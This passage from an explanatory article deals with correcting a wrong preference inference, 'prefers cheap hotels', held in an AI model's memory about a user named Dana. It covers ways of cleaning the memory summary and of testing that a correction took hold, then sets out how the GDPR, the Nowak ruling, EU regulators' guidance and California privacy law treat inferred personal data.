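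Three ways of cleaning the summary worked equally well: rewriting it from the cleaned conversation, removing the code from every copy, and replacing the code with a redaction mark. For Dana's profile, rewriting is probably best, since a redaction mark beside "hotels" would look odd and still hint that something had been there.

The random codes made the test precise, because the agent could produce one only by finding it in memory. But Chen and colleagues searched for exact matches, and preferences rarely stay in the same words. "Prefers cheap hotels" might become "travels on a tight budget", which this test would miss. A developer checking whether a correction has worked should therefore search the memory for the old phrase and also ask the assistant for a hotel to see what it suggests.

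### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments. Peter Nowak had failed an accountancy exam and asked to see his script, and the court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. On that reasoning, the inference "prefers cheap hotels" is Dana's personal data even though she never said it.

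Four articles of the GDPR bear on her case:

| Article | What it requires or allows | What it means for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Companies must keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for, and hold no more than they need | The company should take reasonable steps to fix or erase a wrong guess |
| 15 | People can get a copy of their data and learn how a company uses it | She can ask to see the guess |
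| 16 | People can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed | She can ask for a correction, or add that her employer set the limit |
| 17 | People can have data erased on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs it | She can ask for the guess to go, though the right has exceptions |

The right of access fairly clearly covers data that a company has inferred, such as the results of a personalisation process. The European Data Protection Board (2023), which brings together the national regulators, includes such data in its guidelines on that right. For correction, Google gives Gemini users a form for reporting inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers and also points them to the memory summary.

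It is less clear when an opinion counts as inaccurate. The court in *Nowak* said that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after an exam, since the answers are meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. Its example of an inaccurate opinion was an examiner's comments that fail to record what the examiner thought. On a narrow reading, Dana's record is accurate as long as it reports what the assistant concluded, however poor the reasoning. On a broader reading, the record is meant to predict what she wants, so it is inaccurate if the prediction is wrong.

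*Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), from the Article 29 Working Party of EU regulators, supports a right to challenge a profile as well as the data behind it. In one of its examples, a medical system puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never develops the disease, because it expressed only a probability. But the patient can still add a statement, for example with the results of a more detailed test.

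A more careful record can be harder to correct. Dana can show that "prefers cheap hotels" is false by saying that she doesn't. "May prefer cheaper hotels, 46%" is a better record, but it would be harder for her to prove inaccurate because it allows that she may not. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European law protects people too weakly against this kind of data, and propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences.

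California's privacy law defines personal information to include inferences that a business uses to create a profile of someone's preferences. In March 2022, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method it used, but it can't withhold the inferences on that ground alone. Courts give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

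Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. The state's regulations require businesses to consider, among other things, whether the information is objective or subjective, which leaves some doubt about whether they must correct an assistant's guesses. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information that a business collected from the person, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an assistant's conclusions.

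California law allows a business to keep a confidential record of deletion requests for limited purposes. The GDPR has no equally specific rule for the marker that stops a guess from returning. A company could argue that a short marker is the minimum it needs to respect Dana's wishes. It would find it harder to justify a marker that repeats a sensitive guess in full, or one it keeps after she asked it to erase everything on the subject.
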